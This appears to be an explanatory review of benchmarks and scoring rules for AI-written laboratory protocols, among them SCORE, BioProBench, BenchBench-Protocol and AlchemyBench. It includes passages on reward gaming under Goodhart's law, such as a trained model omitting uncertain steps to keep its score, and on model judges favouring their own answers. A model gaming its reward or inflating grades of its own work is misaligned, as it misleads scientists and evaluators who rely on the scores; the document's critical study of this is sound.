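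Version B loses almost nothing for its storage temperature error, at most 0.1, because the temperature affects only half a point in one of five pairs. The loss is probably smaller. If the program splits "−80 °C" into a minus sign, the number, a degree sign and a C, version B still matches three of the four pieces and loses 0.025.

Version C fails the order test, as it should. This improves on BioPlanner's Levenshtein distance, which could not distinguish C from A. But C loses only one point for the failure, while A loses more for its two extra steps. Version D does even better than C, although its cells are frozen unprotected, because the order test allows omissions and the missing step is left out of the average. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics do not yet capture dependencies between steps, and the need for glycerol before freezing is one such dependency.

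As with BLEU, the example is weak evidence about averages over many protocols. But it shows which errors lower SCORE only slightly, and this matters more once a team trains a model to maximize SCORE.

### Thoth against larger models

Thoth is a small model that Sun and colleagues built from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model). They trained it first on the text of protocols, then on question-and-answer examples, and finally by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a question and training favors those with higher SCOREs.

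For testing, they report the components of SCORE separately, along with word-overlap measures. The table gives three of the components and the average of all nine measures, each out of 100.

| Model | Same number of steps | Identical sequence of actions | Detail | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thoth | 53.0 | 25.5 | 46.6 | 52.1 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 44.0 | 24.0 | 40.0 | 48.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.7 | 21.4 | 41.7 | 48.2 |
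| Claude Opus 4.1 | 34.6 | 21.8 | 41.3 | 45.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.3 | 11.2 | 28.9 | 34.3 |
| GPT-5 | 18.8 | 11.4 | 27.8 | 32.8 |

Thoth scores far higher than the model it started from and has the highest average in the table. The other models are now old, so the table doesn't show what current models can do. Thoth's lead is uneven. It reproduced the exact sequence of actions in 25.5% of cases against 24.0% for ChatGPT-4o, a difference of about nine questions in 600, which could easily be chance. Its clearest advantage was in matching the number of steps in the reference. On questions about safety, Thoth averaged 50.0, behind eight of the general models, including DeepSeek-V3 at 52.9.

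GPT-5 scored surprisingly low in the table, below Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, and far below the older ChatGPT-4o. But when Sun and colleagues gave these models questions from *BioProBench* that have a single right answer, GPT-5 did better than ChatGPT-4o. It answered 71% of questions about protocols correctly, against 61%, and put shuffled steps in exactly the right order 49% of the time, against 42%. GPT-5 may therefore have scored low at writing protocols because it writes them differently from the references, rather than because it knows less about them. It matched the reference's number of steps less than a fifth of the time, which suggests that it wrote longer or more finely divided protocols.

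Sun and colleagues instead think the cause is that reasoning models overthink the task and produce long procedures unsuited to a laboratory. Their main example is a question about the exact steps that a named published protocol uses for "fixing and staining" spheroids (small balls of cultured cells). The reference has four steps: wash, remove the liquid, incubate in a fixative, and wash again. Grok 4 wrote 13 steps and OpenAI's o1 wrote 19, and both continued on to antibody staining.

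SCORE gives zero to any answer to this question that has six or more steps, whatever the steps contain. The paper criticizes Grok 4 for going "far beyond the intended fixation step". But the question asks how to fix and stain cells, and the four-step reference leaves out staining, so a scientist who received it would have to ask again. However, the question is about one particular protocol, and Grok 4 gave a generic procedure. The low score is fair if the aim is to test recall of that document, but it is poor evidence that Grok 4's steps would fail in a laboratory.

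Evidence from human readers could settle such disputes. The conference version of the paper has an appendix on how consistent the metric is with human judgment, but the main results depend entirely on automatic comparisons with a single reference.

### Why rules and not a model judge

A model judge might have recognized that the spheroid question called for staining. Sun and colleagues agree that model judges come closer to human preferences than word overlap does, but they object to the computation required. In reinforcement learning, even a small judge has to run on every answer that the model being trained writes.

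Thoth's reinforcement stage used about 10,200 questions, with five answers to each and 15 passes through the data, which comes to roughly 766,000 answers to score. The team also trained more than twenty variants of Thoth to test different rewards and training methods. SCORE needs only a few string comparisons per answer. It also gives the same answer the same score every time, and a researcher can see which component caused a low score.

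This is a good reason to use rules during training, but a much weaker reason to use them in the final test. That test has about 600 questions, so Sun and colleagues could have afforded to have a model grade the answers, and probably a few biologists as well.

### Training on the metric

Training also pushes a model to exploit any weakness in the scoring rule, a problem often called Goodhart's law. If the same metric is used as both the reward and the test, the resulting gains in score will look like progress.

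Models can make some easy gains of this kind on SCORE. Suppose the reference has ten steps and the model's version of the last one is uncertain. Leaving it out gives a count term of cos(15°), which lowers the score by only about 3%. Including it with the wrong objects would lower the score by about 6%, because the step would bring down the average for detail. Leaving out uncertain steps is therefore safer for the model's score, although a reader would rather have a doubtful step with a warning than none at all.

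Sun and colleagues multiply the components partly to prevent such exploits, since good details can't make up for a terrible step count. The paper doesn't show that Thoth learned to omit steps it was unsure of, but it does show how closely a model follows its reward. When the team removed the step-count part of the reward, the share of answers with the right number of steps fell from 53% to 10%, while the detail score fell only from 46.6 to 43.7. When they removed the order test instead, exact sequences fell from 25.5% to 12.8%. Training on word overlap gave the best BLEU but worse ordering. In each case the model improved most at what it was rewarded for, so a high SCORE after training on SCORE partly shows that the training worked.

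The best defense of Thoth is its performance on measures that were not part of its reward. It led on METEOR, another text-similarity measure (47.4, against 46.2 for the best general model), and on matching keywords (54.1 against 52.3). These margins are small, and both measures use the same references, so a model could also score higher on them by learning the style of SciRecipe's answers. Thoth's results on three outside sets of scientific questions are more independent evidence. It scored an average of 10.9 points above Qwen3-8B on these, but they test knowledge rather than the ability to write a protocol.

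Thoth did best of all on questions from *BioProBench*, where its accuracy at detecting whether a step contained an error was 81%, compared with 68% for GPT-5. But Thoth's training data included over 100,000 error-detection examples from the same benchmark. Sun and colleagues warn that test material may have leaked into the training set and ask readers to treat these results as "reference only".

### BioProBench and its generation task

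*BioProBench* contains 556,171 exercises built from 26,933 protocols, over two thirds of which come from Protocols.io and JoVE, a journal of filmed experiments. Writing a protocol is one of five kinds of exercise. The others are answering multiple-choice questions, putting steps in order, finding errors, and explaining the reasoning behind an answer. The test uses about 1,000 exercises of each kind, all reviewed by biologists.

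The paper describes the writing task as assembling steps that are all "explicitly present in the provided context", but its sample prompt contains none of the steps. It contains only a request for the key steps in one part of a gene-editing experiment and instructions for formatting the list. A model that receives only the question has to guess which of many possible procedures the reference follows, whereas a model given the steps would only have to copy them out carefully. The low scores make it more plausible that the models received only the question.

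To compare a protocol with the reference, a program measures the cosine similarity of vectors, as SciBERTScore does, but for whole steps and with a general-purpose sentence model. Two steps match if their similarity is at least 0.7, a threshold that the team chose after trying others. There are two step-level scores:

step recall = reference steps that match at least one generated step / all reference steps

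step precision = generated steps that match at least one reference step / all generated steps

Unlike SCORE, this method doesn't depend on identical action words, so "spin down the cells" can match "centrifuge the culture". It also lets one generated step match several reference steps, which is lenient towards a model that combines two instructions in one sentence. But neither score accounts for the order of the steps or measures the parameters separately.

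In the frozen stock example, version C gets full marks on both scores because it has the same five sentences as the reference. Version B almost certainly does too, because a missing minus sign hardly changes the vector that represents a sentence's meaning. Version A, the correct one, again comes last. It has full recall, but its precision falls to 71% if its two extra steps match nothing.

The ten models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, did badly at writing protocols. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest step recall, at 42.8%, and the models' step precision ranged from about 20% to 32%. The paper calls this a "comprehensive failure" and concludes that the models omitted more than half of the necessary steps and added irrelevant or invented ones.

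The models did better on the comprehension tasks, though it is generous to call their general comprehension high, as the abstract does. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on multiple-choice questions, at 70%. It also put steps in exactly the right order 52% of the time, and most of its other attempts were nearly right. The models handled questions about procedures better than questions about quantities.

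Finding errors was harder. Accuracy ranged from 56% to 65%, and guessing would have given about 50%, since the reported figures imply that about half of the steps contained an error. GPT-4 Turbo found only 16% of the errors. DeepSeek-R1 found 66% but raised more false alarms. When the models had to explain what was wrong, a model judge found that even the best model's explanations matched the known error only 45% of the time. The judge only had to compare each explanation with the known error, and human experts agreed with it on 94% of a sample of 200.

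The gap between a step recall of 43% and an accuracy of 70% can't show how much worse the models are at writing protocols than at understanding them, because the two measures are on different scales. Unlike a multiple-choice question, a request for a protocol has many right answers. The paper treats every step in the reference as necessary and every unmatched step as surplus, so a model that described another valid method would get the same low scores as one that invented nonsense.

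Two other results fit this explanation. Asking the models to reason step by step before writing lowered most of their scores, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's recall fell to 39%. The extra reasoning might have introduced mistakes, but it might equally have led to procedures that differ from the reference. The team also built ProAgent, which searches the *BioProBench* corpus before it answers, and its step recall rose to 62%. The search presumably supplied facts that the models lacked, but it could also have shown ProAgent how these particular protocols tend to divide work into steps. On 108 protocol questions from another benchmark, the same search added only about four points.

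The paper reports that its step scores agreed with a model judge better than keyword matching did, though keyword matching is a weak baseline. It presents this result as agreement with expert judgment, but the comparison it describes is with the model judge.

### One reference, many correct protocols

Like BioPlanner, SCORE and *BioProBench* compare a protocol with a single reference, although there may be dozens of correct protocols. Even when the comparison works perfectly, the scores are hard to interpret because nobody knows how well a good protocol should score. If two experienced microbiologists wrote instructions for freezing *E. coli* and a program graded one set against the other, the score might be 90% or 50%. A model's step recall of 43% would be poor if the experts scored 90%, but respectable if they scored 50%.

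Researchers could measure this by scoring independent descriptions of the same technique against each other, which would give a human baseline. A corpus of nearly 27,000 protocols must contain many such descriptions. Sun and colleagues have already done part of the work by using a program to group protocols with similar titles, so that they could remove near-duplicates while preparing SciRecipe. Some of those groups will be copies with small changes, but others could provide several valid references for one experiment.

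The most obvious remedy is to score a protocol against several references and keep the best result. BLEU already allowed for multiple references in translation. If the answer key for the frozen stock also included a protocol that spins and resuspends the cells, version A would score a full 2.5 on SCORE, while version C would stay at 1.47. The program should keep the best score for the whole protocol, not for each step, because otherwise a model could score well by combining halves of two methods that don't work together. Extra references don't help with version B, which would still score at least 2.40. They are also hard to collect for unusual experiments, which may have only one published protocol.

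Another common proposal is to give partial credit for step order. Sun and colleagues tried a softer order test, similar to the one in BioProAgent, but kept the strict test. In the enzyme example, the softer test gives an answer that swaps lysing and centrifuging 0.75 for order instead of 0. Thoth matched the exact sequence less often when trained with the softer test than with the strict one (20.8% against 25.5%), and it matched the number of steps much less often (35% against 53%).

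The softer order test would also make the scoring of the frozen stock example worse. Version C would get 0.8 for order and rise to 2.27, close to a perfect score, while version A would stay at 1.17 because its low score comes from the step count, not the order. A more forgiving step count that penalized only missing steps would raise A to 2.35, but a model could then pad its protocols with useless steps without penalty. Partial credit helps only if it goes to differences that don't matter, and SCORE has no way to identify them.

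A person who knows the experiment can supply that information by marking the glycerol and the minus sign as essential and the extra spin as optional. Sivakumar and colleagues took this approach and had scientists review weighted lists of what a correct answer must address. *K-Bench* describes giving up "a clean reference key" in return for tasks closer to real scientific work. Other researchers have dropped the reference altogether and built programs that check each step for errors.

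## BenchBench-Protocol: grading with a weighted rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria, usually weighted, that a grader applies to a protocol one by one. A grader with a rubric can accept any protocol that gets the important things right, however its author worded or divided the steps. But somebody first has to decide which things are important, and the grader has to recognize them in unfamiliar wording. BenchBench-Protocol, which Benchling released in August 2026, takes its criteria from changes that scientists made to published protocols. Benchling sells software that scientists use to plan and record laboratory work, so its systems handle many such changes.

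### From a scientist's edit to a rubric

Published protocols rarely fit a new laboratory exactly. In *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, Singhal describes how scientists adjust a method for different instruments, replace reagents with ones they already have, and tune incubation times until it works. Sivakumar and colleagues compared published protocols with the versions that scientists had modified on Benchling. They based a question and a rubric on each difference, with criteria for the change and its effects on later steps.

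For example, suppose a laboratory making the frozen stock of *E. coli* has 80% glycerol instead of 50%. Mixing equal volumes would give a final concentration of 40%, well above the usual 15 to 25%, so the scientist would have to change the volumes too. A rubric for this question might give credit for noticing the problem and for calculating the new volumes.

The model receives a question phrased as a scientist would ask it, along with the published protocol and internet access, and answers in free text. The 149 tasks come from 96 protocols in nine areas of biology. The main job is checking a plan in 38 tasks, interpreting a measurement in 35, working out why an experiment went wrong in 29 and record-keeping in 23. Only 14 tasks are mainly about specifying or adapting a procedure, so the overall score reflects judgment about protocols more than the ability to write one from start to finish.

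At least two scientists reviewed each task independently. All had a PhD in a relevant field and had worked as scientists for at least three years. They rated the question's relevance and soundness, the rubric's accuracy and depth of reasoning, and the overall quality. Sivakumar and colleagues kept only tasks that received one of the top two ratings on everything except depth of reasoning.

The scientists approved the rubrics, but GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, graded the answers, one criterion at a time and without web access. Their review is therefore good evidence that the criteria are sound, but it isn't evidence that Terra applied them correctly.

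A scientist's edit may also be the wrong answer. Nicholas Larus-Stone, who leads Benchling's AI work, says in *Benchling envisions vibe coding cutting R&D app development time* (Buntz, 2026) that the tasks come from protocols that scientists physically carried out. This ties the questions to real work, but a scientist may have changed a step only because a reagent was out of stock, and the experiment may still have failed. Singhal mentions separating "idiosyncratic decisions from sound scientific reasoning" as one of the skills the work required.

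The usual alternative is to have experts invent the tasks. For *LifeSciBench* (Liu, Ho and colleagues), a test from OpenAI and Tacit Labs, 173 scientists wrote 750 tasks with an average of 25 criteria each. Sivakumar and colleagues object that the changes an expert finds plausible may differ from those scientists actually make with the reagents, instruments and earlier results they have.

### The scoring rule

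The grader gives each criterion 0 for no credit, 1 for partial credit or 2 for full credit. The score is the weighted total divided by the highest possible total:

score = sum of (weight × grade) / sum of (weight × 2)

Sivakumar and colleagues chose only three grades because a model judge applies a coarse scale more consistently than a fine one.

An invented rubric for the frozen stock might have three criteria:

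- Weight 5: mixes the culture with glycerol to a final 15 to 25% before freezing
- Weight 3: grows a single colony overnight in broth at 37 °C
- Weight 2: stores the tube at −80 °C

Suppose a protocol handles the glycerol correctly, omits the incubation temperature and stores the tube at 80 °C. It might receive grades of 2, 1 and 0, for a score of (5 × 2 + 3 × 1 + 2 × 0) / 20 = 13/20, or 0.65. The four versions from the earlier examples would score as follows.

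| Version | Correct? | Glycerol (5) | Growth (3) | Storage (2) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: spins and resuspends first | yes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| B: stores at 80 °C | no | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.80 |
| C: freezes before glycerol | no | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| D: no glycerol | no | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |

Version A now ranks first, because this rubric deducts no points for its two extra steps, which the earlier measures penalized. The rubric would not penalize a harmful extra step either. If a protocol met all three criteria but also included a step to boil the culture before adding glycerol, it would score 1.00.

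Version B still scores 0.80, although every cell in the tube dies. Raising the weight on storage would help here, but an experiment may have many steps that can each ruin it, and they can't all have most of the weight. With 25 equally weighted criteria, a protocol that fails one of them scores 0.96.

Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, propose a measure of this problem called failure score retention, which is the highest score a response can keep after failing one essential criterion and meeting all the others. For the frozen stock rubric it is 0.80. They also found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics put more of the score on less essential requirements. However, a panel of five experts simulated by GPT-5.5 decided what was essential, and the rubrics were for professional and computing tasks, so the 10-of-48 figure is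 only a rough warning about biology rubrics.

A rubric made from an edit may also omit anything the scientist left unchanged. In the example with 80% glycerol, the storage temperature stays the same, so the rubric might not mention it. A model that rewrote the whole protocol and dropped the minus sign from the temperature would then get full marks.

### Making one error count

The most direct remedy is to give zero to any answer that fails a mandatory criterion. *KWBench* (2026), a test of professional knowledge work, does this. An answer that passes every mandatory criterion starts at 0.40 and earns the rest from optional criteria. *KWBench* justifies the rule by arguing that a financial model with the wrong discount rate is worse than useless, however well its author explains it. If the rubric made storage at −80 °C mandatory, version B would get zero.

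A veto also makes the grader's mistakes affect the score much more. Suppose a model judge wrongly fails 5% of the mandatory criteria that a protocol meets, and that its mistakes are independent. With five mandatory criteria, a perfect protocol would get zero 23% of the time.

A cap does less damage when the grader is wrong. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a software engineering test, caps the score at, for example, 0.60 when a submission fails an essential criterion. But most of its criteria are programs that check how the software behaves, and criteria graded by a language model carry less than 1% of the total weight. Protocols rarely allow such checks, so a cap on a protocol's score would usually depend on the judgment of a person or a model.

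Another option is to subtract points for specific errors. *PRBench* (2025), which covers finance and law, uses negative weights down to −10 for errors that make an answer fundamentally invalid. A 10-point penalty would lower version B's score from 8 out of 10 to −2. Negative criteria could also penalize the boiled culture, if the rubric's writer had anticipated it.

A pass mark is less useful for catching fatal errors. *LifeSciBench* reports both a model's average score and how often it reaches 70% on a task. GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for the life sciences, averaged 57.6% but passed only 36.1% of the tasks. The pass rate is stricter than the average, but it doesn't depend on which criteria an answer failed, and version B would pass comfortably.

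BenchBench-Protocol uses the plain weighted sum, so a score of 80% could come from an excellent answer with a few small omissions or from an answer that would ruin the experiment.

### What the models scored

Nine models each attempted every task ten times. The table shows, as percentages, the average score, the average of each task's best score, and the share of attempts that produced no valid answer.

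| Model | Average | Best of ten | No valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.2 | 75.3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.1 | 57.5 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 45.7 | 62.8 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 45.3 | 57.7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.3 | 52.7 | 0 |
| Inkling | 39.4 | 54.1 | 1.9 |
| Grok 4.5 | 38.9 | 53.3 | 0.7 |
| GLM 5.2 | 36.9 | 54.9 | 12.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 34.1 | 47.6 | 7.1 |

Claude Opus 5 leads on both measures, but the order below it changes. When only the best answers count, Kimi K3 moves clearly ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, and GLM 5.2 rises from eighth place to fifth. Sivakumar and colleagues explain that Sol's answers were more consistent and followed the protocol's constraints more closely, while some of Kimi K3's were weaker and others more complete.

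Formatting accounts for some of the change. Refusals and answers in the wrong format scored zero. GLM 5.2 made formatting errors in 181 of its 1,490 attempts, but its valid answers averaged 42.0%, slightly better than GPT-5.6 Luna's. Taking the best of ten attempts removes nearly all of this penalty, because a zero has no effect if another attempt scores higher.

The best-of-ten figures are an upper bound on what a scientist could get by asking repeatedly, because the program picks the answer with the highest grade, and a scientist choosing between ten plausible answers would not have the grades. The program will also sometimes pick an answer that the grader overrated.

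The failures suggest a lack of practical experience. Singhal describes models that accepted a measurement without considering calibration, or treated a sample as pure despite visible evidence that it wasn't. According to Sivakumar and colleagues, the models did better at drawing conclusions from evidence than at answering questions about which cause or approach an expert would consider the "most likely" or "best". The models may lack the tacit knowledge these questions require. But two good scientists might also answer them differently, and a rubric based on one scientist's choice could mark down the other's.

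### A second grader

GPT-5.6 Terra graded its own answers as well as all the others. To check whether the choice of grader mattered, Sivakumar and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 regrade the answers to 20 of the tasks with the same instructions. The two models gave the same grade 81.2% of the time and almost never differed by two levels. Cohen's kappa would be about 0.72 if both models used the three grades equally often, and lower if one grade was much more common.

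Claude Opus 5 scored the answers 5.7 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 3.8 to 7.8). A one-level difference is worth half the credit for a criterion, so, ignoring the weights, Claude Opus 5 must have given the higher grade in about four out of five disagreements.

The paper's main text reports "no significant scoring differences" between the two graders. This is wrong by the usual definition, because the interval in the appendix excludes zero, as do the separate intervals for all nine models. The claim is more defensible as a statement about rankings, since the top five models finished in the same order under both graders and the only changes were two swaps between adjacent models lower down.

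Claude Opus 5 raised the scores of its own answers the most, scoring them 10.6 points higher than Terra had. It scored the other eight models an average of 5.1 points higher. Its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on these tasks therefore grew from 7.4 points to 10.7.

Self-preference, a model judge's tendency to favor its own text, would produce this pattern. But a lenient grader without that bias could produce a similar one, because a strong answer contains more points that are nearly correct and that a lenient grader can score higher. Sol, the second-best model, also had the second-largest increase, at 7.3 points. The gap looks smaller in relative terms, with Claude Opus 5 raising its own scores by 19% and those of Sol, Kimi K3 and Inkling by about 15% each.

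Claude Opus 5 may also have been right, since it scored much higher than Terra on the benchmark and may have recognized correct points that Terra missed. The comparison shows only the difference between the two graders, so it's also possible that Terra was too harsh on a competitor's answers. There is little sign that Terra favored OpenAI's models in general, because Claude Opus 5 raised Sol's scores more than those of any other company's model.

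Scientists would have to grade some of the same answers to separate these explanations. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) point out in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* that a judge that overrates its own answers may just overrate all answers. They count how often a judge passes a criterion that the answer fails, and compare the rate for the judge's own answers with the rate for answers from unrelated models. BenchBench-Protocol has no human grades that would allow this comparison.

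Whatever the explanation, it doesn't undermine Claude Opus 5's first place. The published 59.2% came from Terra, the stricter grader, which wouldn't be expected to favor a model from another company. The absolute score is less secure, because the other grader might have produced a figure in the high sixties.

### Deductions, with an expert's signature

*BioMARS 2.0*, from November 2026, gives experts a larger part in the grading. Four language models each wrote two protocols per task for 47 tasks, one within BioMARS and one with FlashRAG, a simpler tool that retrieves documents for the model to use, for a total of 376 protocols. The rubric divides 100 points among five dimensions.

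| Dimension | Points | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | 30 | Add the weights of the required parts; subtract 2 for each unrelated experiment |
| Accuracy | 30 | Subtract 1, 2 or 4 for each defect |
| Logic | 20 | Subtract 1, 2 or 3 for each defect |
| Structure | 10 | Add up to 2 for each of five criteria |
| Detail | 10 | Multiply the average share of parameters kept by 10 |

Subtracting points from full marks lets a grader penalize a harmful step that nobody foresaw, which a list of requirements does not. But the deductions are small. Version B would keep at least 96 points, and version C would keep at least 97 if the grader counted the wrong order as one defect in logic. The deductions handle these fatal errors even worse than the weighted rubric, which took 20% from version B and half from version C.

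BioMARS beat FlashRAG by 12 to 16 points on average, depending on the model. With Qwen 3.6 Flash, the score rose from 78.4 to 94.7. Much of this large difference came from BioMARS keeping more of the source article's content and parameters. We can't tell from the scores how many protocols had an error that would ruin the experiment, since an accuracy loss of 12 points could come from three of the worst defects or a dozen trivial ones.

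The scoring was "system-assisted". Domain experts then reviewed the assessments and confirmed the final scores. This is better than having a model grade alone, but the experts may have been influenced by anchoring, the tendency to give an estimate close to a number one has already seen. An expert who would have given a protocol 80 might approve a proposed 92 because it doesn't seem clearly wrong.

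*BioMARS 2.0* does not report how often the experts changed a score, which would be the simplest clue to whether the software's proposed scores influenced them. Its confidence intervals account for the choice of tasks but not for uncertainty in the ratings. A direct test would be to raise a random selection of the proposed scores by ten points and see whether the experts' final scores rose too. If they did, it would mean that the experts' scores partly reflect the software's proposals.

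In older work on BioResearcher, the system for computational experiments that Luo and colleagues described in 2024, three experts checked GPT-4o's grading of 18 protocols. They upheld 80.4% of its assessments on average, but only 71.3% of those on correctness. This is some indirect evidence that experts who see a model's verdict can reject it, at least when their job is to look for mistakes.

The agreement figures are less reassuring. Luo and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders. It was 0.95 when the experts checked the model's verdicts on correctness and 0.85 when experts graded the correctness of the same 18 protocols themselves. Anchoring could explain the difference, since people who start from the same verdict are less likely to disagree. But accepting or rejecting a verdict may also be easier than grading a step.

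BioResearcher's own metrics are an early example of a score in five parts. Completeness is the number of steps in the protocol divided by that number plus the steps a judge thinks are missing. Logical soundness is the share of steps in a reasonable place, and the judge scores detail and structure directly from 0 to 1. For correctness, Luo and colleagues multiply the share of steps without factual errors by a brevity penalty:

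correctness = brevity penalty × correct steps / all steps

The penalty lowers scores for short steps because longer steps have more room for error. It has no effect if steps average more than 4.42 sentences, but it can halve the score if they are short. Three simpler systems wrote steps of about 1.2 to 1.3 sentences and scored about 0.48 for correctness, while BioResearcher wrote much longer steps and scored 0.895. The paper reports this as an improvement of 84.9%. However, about 97% of the simpler systems' steps were free of errors, compared with roughly 90% of BioResearcher's, so the simpler systems would have scored higher without the penalty.

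BioResearcher's protocols may still have been more useful, because a vague step is easy to get right. But the score already had separate parts for detail and completeness, so the penalty rewards length again, this time as part of correctness. The five-sentence reference for the frozen stock could score at most 0.5 for correctness, even though every step in it is right.

### Scientists' scores and laboratory results

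Sivakumar and colleagues did not have human experts take the test. They relied on reviewers' judgment that the questions were answerable, which is a much weaker standard than showing that scientists can answer them well. If experienced biologists averaged 90%, Claude Opus 5's 59.2% would show a large gap in ability. If they averaged 60%, the same score would mean the model had roughly matched them, or that the rubrics required details most scientists would leave out.

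An easy partial substitute would be to write up each scientist's actual change as an answer and have Terra grade it. These answers should score close to 100%, because the rubrics came from the same changes. A much lower score would suggest a faulty rubric or a grader that misread it. Adding one fatal error to each answer and grading it again would show how much such an error lowers the score.

The benchmark is also a limited guide to everyday use. Its tasks were chosen to be difficult, and a model gets only one reply, with no chance to ask which instruments or reagents the laboratory has. *LabBench*, a later test built from real laboratory records, suggests that such context can matter. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) asked agents to choose the next experiment and graded them on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. The newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5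 both met about 41% of the criteria. The agents rarely chose the right experiment, but one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. A low rubric score can therefore reflect a failure to see what matters, even when the model knows the relevant biology.

Benchling also has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells AI tools to laboratories, and Larus-Stone told Buntz that Benchling works with several leading AI companies to improve their models at this kind of task. This interest is no reason to dismiss the results, but it makes independent grading by scientists more valuable.

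The most important missing evidence is from the laboratory. Sivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark does not directly measure whether a model's advice improves experiments. Laboratory tests of even a few dozen of the nine models' 13,410 answers, with both high and low scores, would begin to show whether advice that works gets higher scores.

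## AlchemyBench: how far expert graders agree

Scientists approved the rubrics in BenchBench-Protocol, but a model did the grading. AlchemyBench, a 2025 benchmark for recipes that make new materials, had people and models grade the same answers. It gives some idea of how closely experts agree, which matters when their scores are used to check a model judge.

A synthesis recipe is the materials science equivalent of a laboratory protocol. In AlchemyBench, each recipe covers raw materials, equipment, procedure and characterization (the measurements that would confirm what the product is). In *Towards Fully-Automated Materials Discovery*, Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to extract over 17,600 recipes from published papers to serve as references and training examples. The model being tested receives only a short summary of the target material, the method and the intended use, and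 has to write the recipe.

A senior scientist chose ten published syntheses, and GPT-4o-mini and o1-mini (both long out of date) each wrote a recipe for all ten. Eight researchers from three institutions then scored the 20 recipes from 1 to 5 on seven criteria. Grading a recipe took 23 minutes on average, so each researcher spent most of a working day on the task, unpaid. Calling them experts is a slight overstatement, since two were doctoral candidates, nearly all the others were master's students, and one of the three groups specialized in computer modelling.

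### A reference beside every recipe

The graders saw the reference recipe next to the model's version, with a link to the original paper. The model judges also received the reference recipe.

One pair from the grading screen shows how much the reference helps a grader. The target is a crystal that contains ammonium, magnesium, diphosphate and water. The reference starts from a diphosphate salt, mixes two solutions at room temperature and waits three days for crystals. The model starts from a simpler phosphate and finishes by heating the solid to 300 °C for an hour, which would almost certainly drive out the water the crystal should contain. A grader who works on transistors might not know this chemistry, but could see from the reference that the original scientists never used a furnace.

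The reference also biases scores towards one method. Two of the seven criteria directly reward similarity to the reference, so a different but valid route loses marks by design, much as version A of the frozen stock did under step alignment. And because the people and the model judges worked from the same reference, they could agree just by counting departures from it. Scientists most need a grader for new recipes that have no reference, and the experiment doesn't show how well the people and the models would agree on those.

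### Agreement on each criterion

Kim and colleagues measure agreement with the intraclass correlation, which compares two kinds of variation:

panel agreement = (B − E) / B

B is the variation between recipes. E is the variation that remains after allowing for differences between recipes and for some graders being stricter throughout. If one grader gives four recipes 5, 4, 4 and 2, and another gives them 4, 3, 3 and 1, the result is 1, the maximum, even though they never gave the same recipe the same score. A result near 0 means that the panel's average score is almost no help in telling which recipes are better.

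The table shows this figure for all eight graders and for the three from the institution that reported the most confidence. The last two columns give the correlation between each group's average score and the scores from the November 2024 version of GPT-4o.

| Criterion | Eight graders | Confident three | GPT-4o and the eight | GPT-4o and the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable materials | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
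| Suitable equipment | 0.63 | 0.63 | −0.25 | 0.10 |
| Complete procedure | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Procedure similar to reference | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Feasible procedure | −0.58 | 0.70 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Suitable characterization | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Properties similar to reference | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Overall | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

The eight graders agreed fairly well about materials and characterization, but not about the procedure. Even on its similarity to the reference, which they could judge by comparing two texts, agreement was only 0.13. Agreement was lowest on feasibility, the criterion closest to what a bench scientist wants to know. The figure was negative but statistically indistinguishable from no agreement, so the panel's average is useless as a measure of feasibility. The negative value isn't evidence that the graders split into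 two opposing camps.

*An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data (2026)* reports a similar pattern in another field. Reviewers who graded AI-generated analyses of wearable sensor data agreed least about reproducibility and plausibility, and most about whether the analysis stated its limitations.

The figures in the table describe the average of a whole panel, which is steadier than any one person's score. A standard formula estimates the agreement for a single grader from the panel figure P and the number of graders k:

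single-grader agreement = P / (k − (k − 1) × P)

For materials, the estimate is 0.33 for a single grader from the panel of eight and 0.34 for one from the confident three. Individuals therefore agreed about equally well in both groups, and the larger panel got a higher figure because it averaged more scores. Kim and colleagues suggest instead that larger panels may agree better on straightforward criteria such as this one. For the overall score, the estimate is 0.21 for one of the eight and 0.50 for one of the three.

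The three confident graders agreed much more on feasibility. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that small, confident groups are more consistent on complex questions. But the three came from the same institution, so their agreement may reflect shared habits rather than expertise. They were also all master's students, while the least confident group included both doctoral candidates.

### The model judges' scores

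BLEU, which measures word overlap, did badly here as well. Its correlation with the eight graders' average overall score was −0.23, while the four model judges' correlations with that average ranged from 0.45 to 0.75. The highest correlation, 0.80, was between the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and the three confident graders. Kim and colleagues chose that version to grade their benchmark.

A judge that perfectly matched the three graders' shared opinion would have an expected correlation of about 0.87 with their average (the square root of their agreement figure), so there is little room to improve on 0.80. But with only 20 recipes, the 95% interval around 0.80 runs from roughly 0.55 to 0.92. The 0.80 is also the best of eight comparisons (four judges and two groups), so it probably overstates the true correlation.

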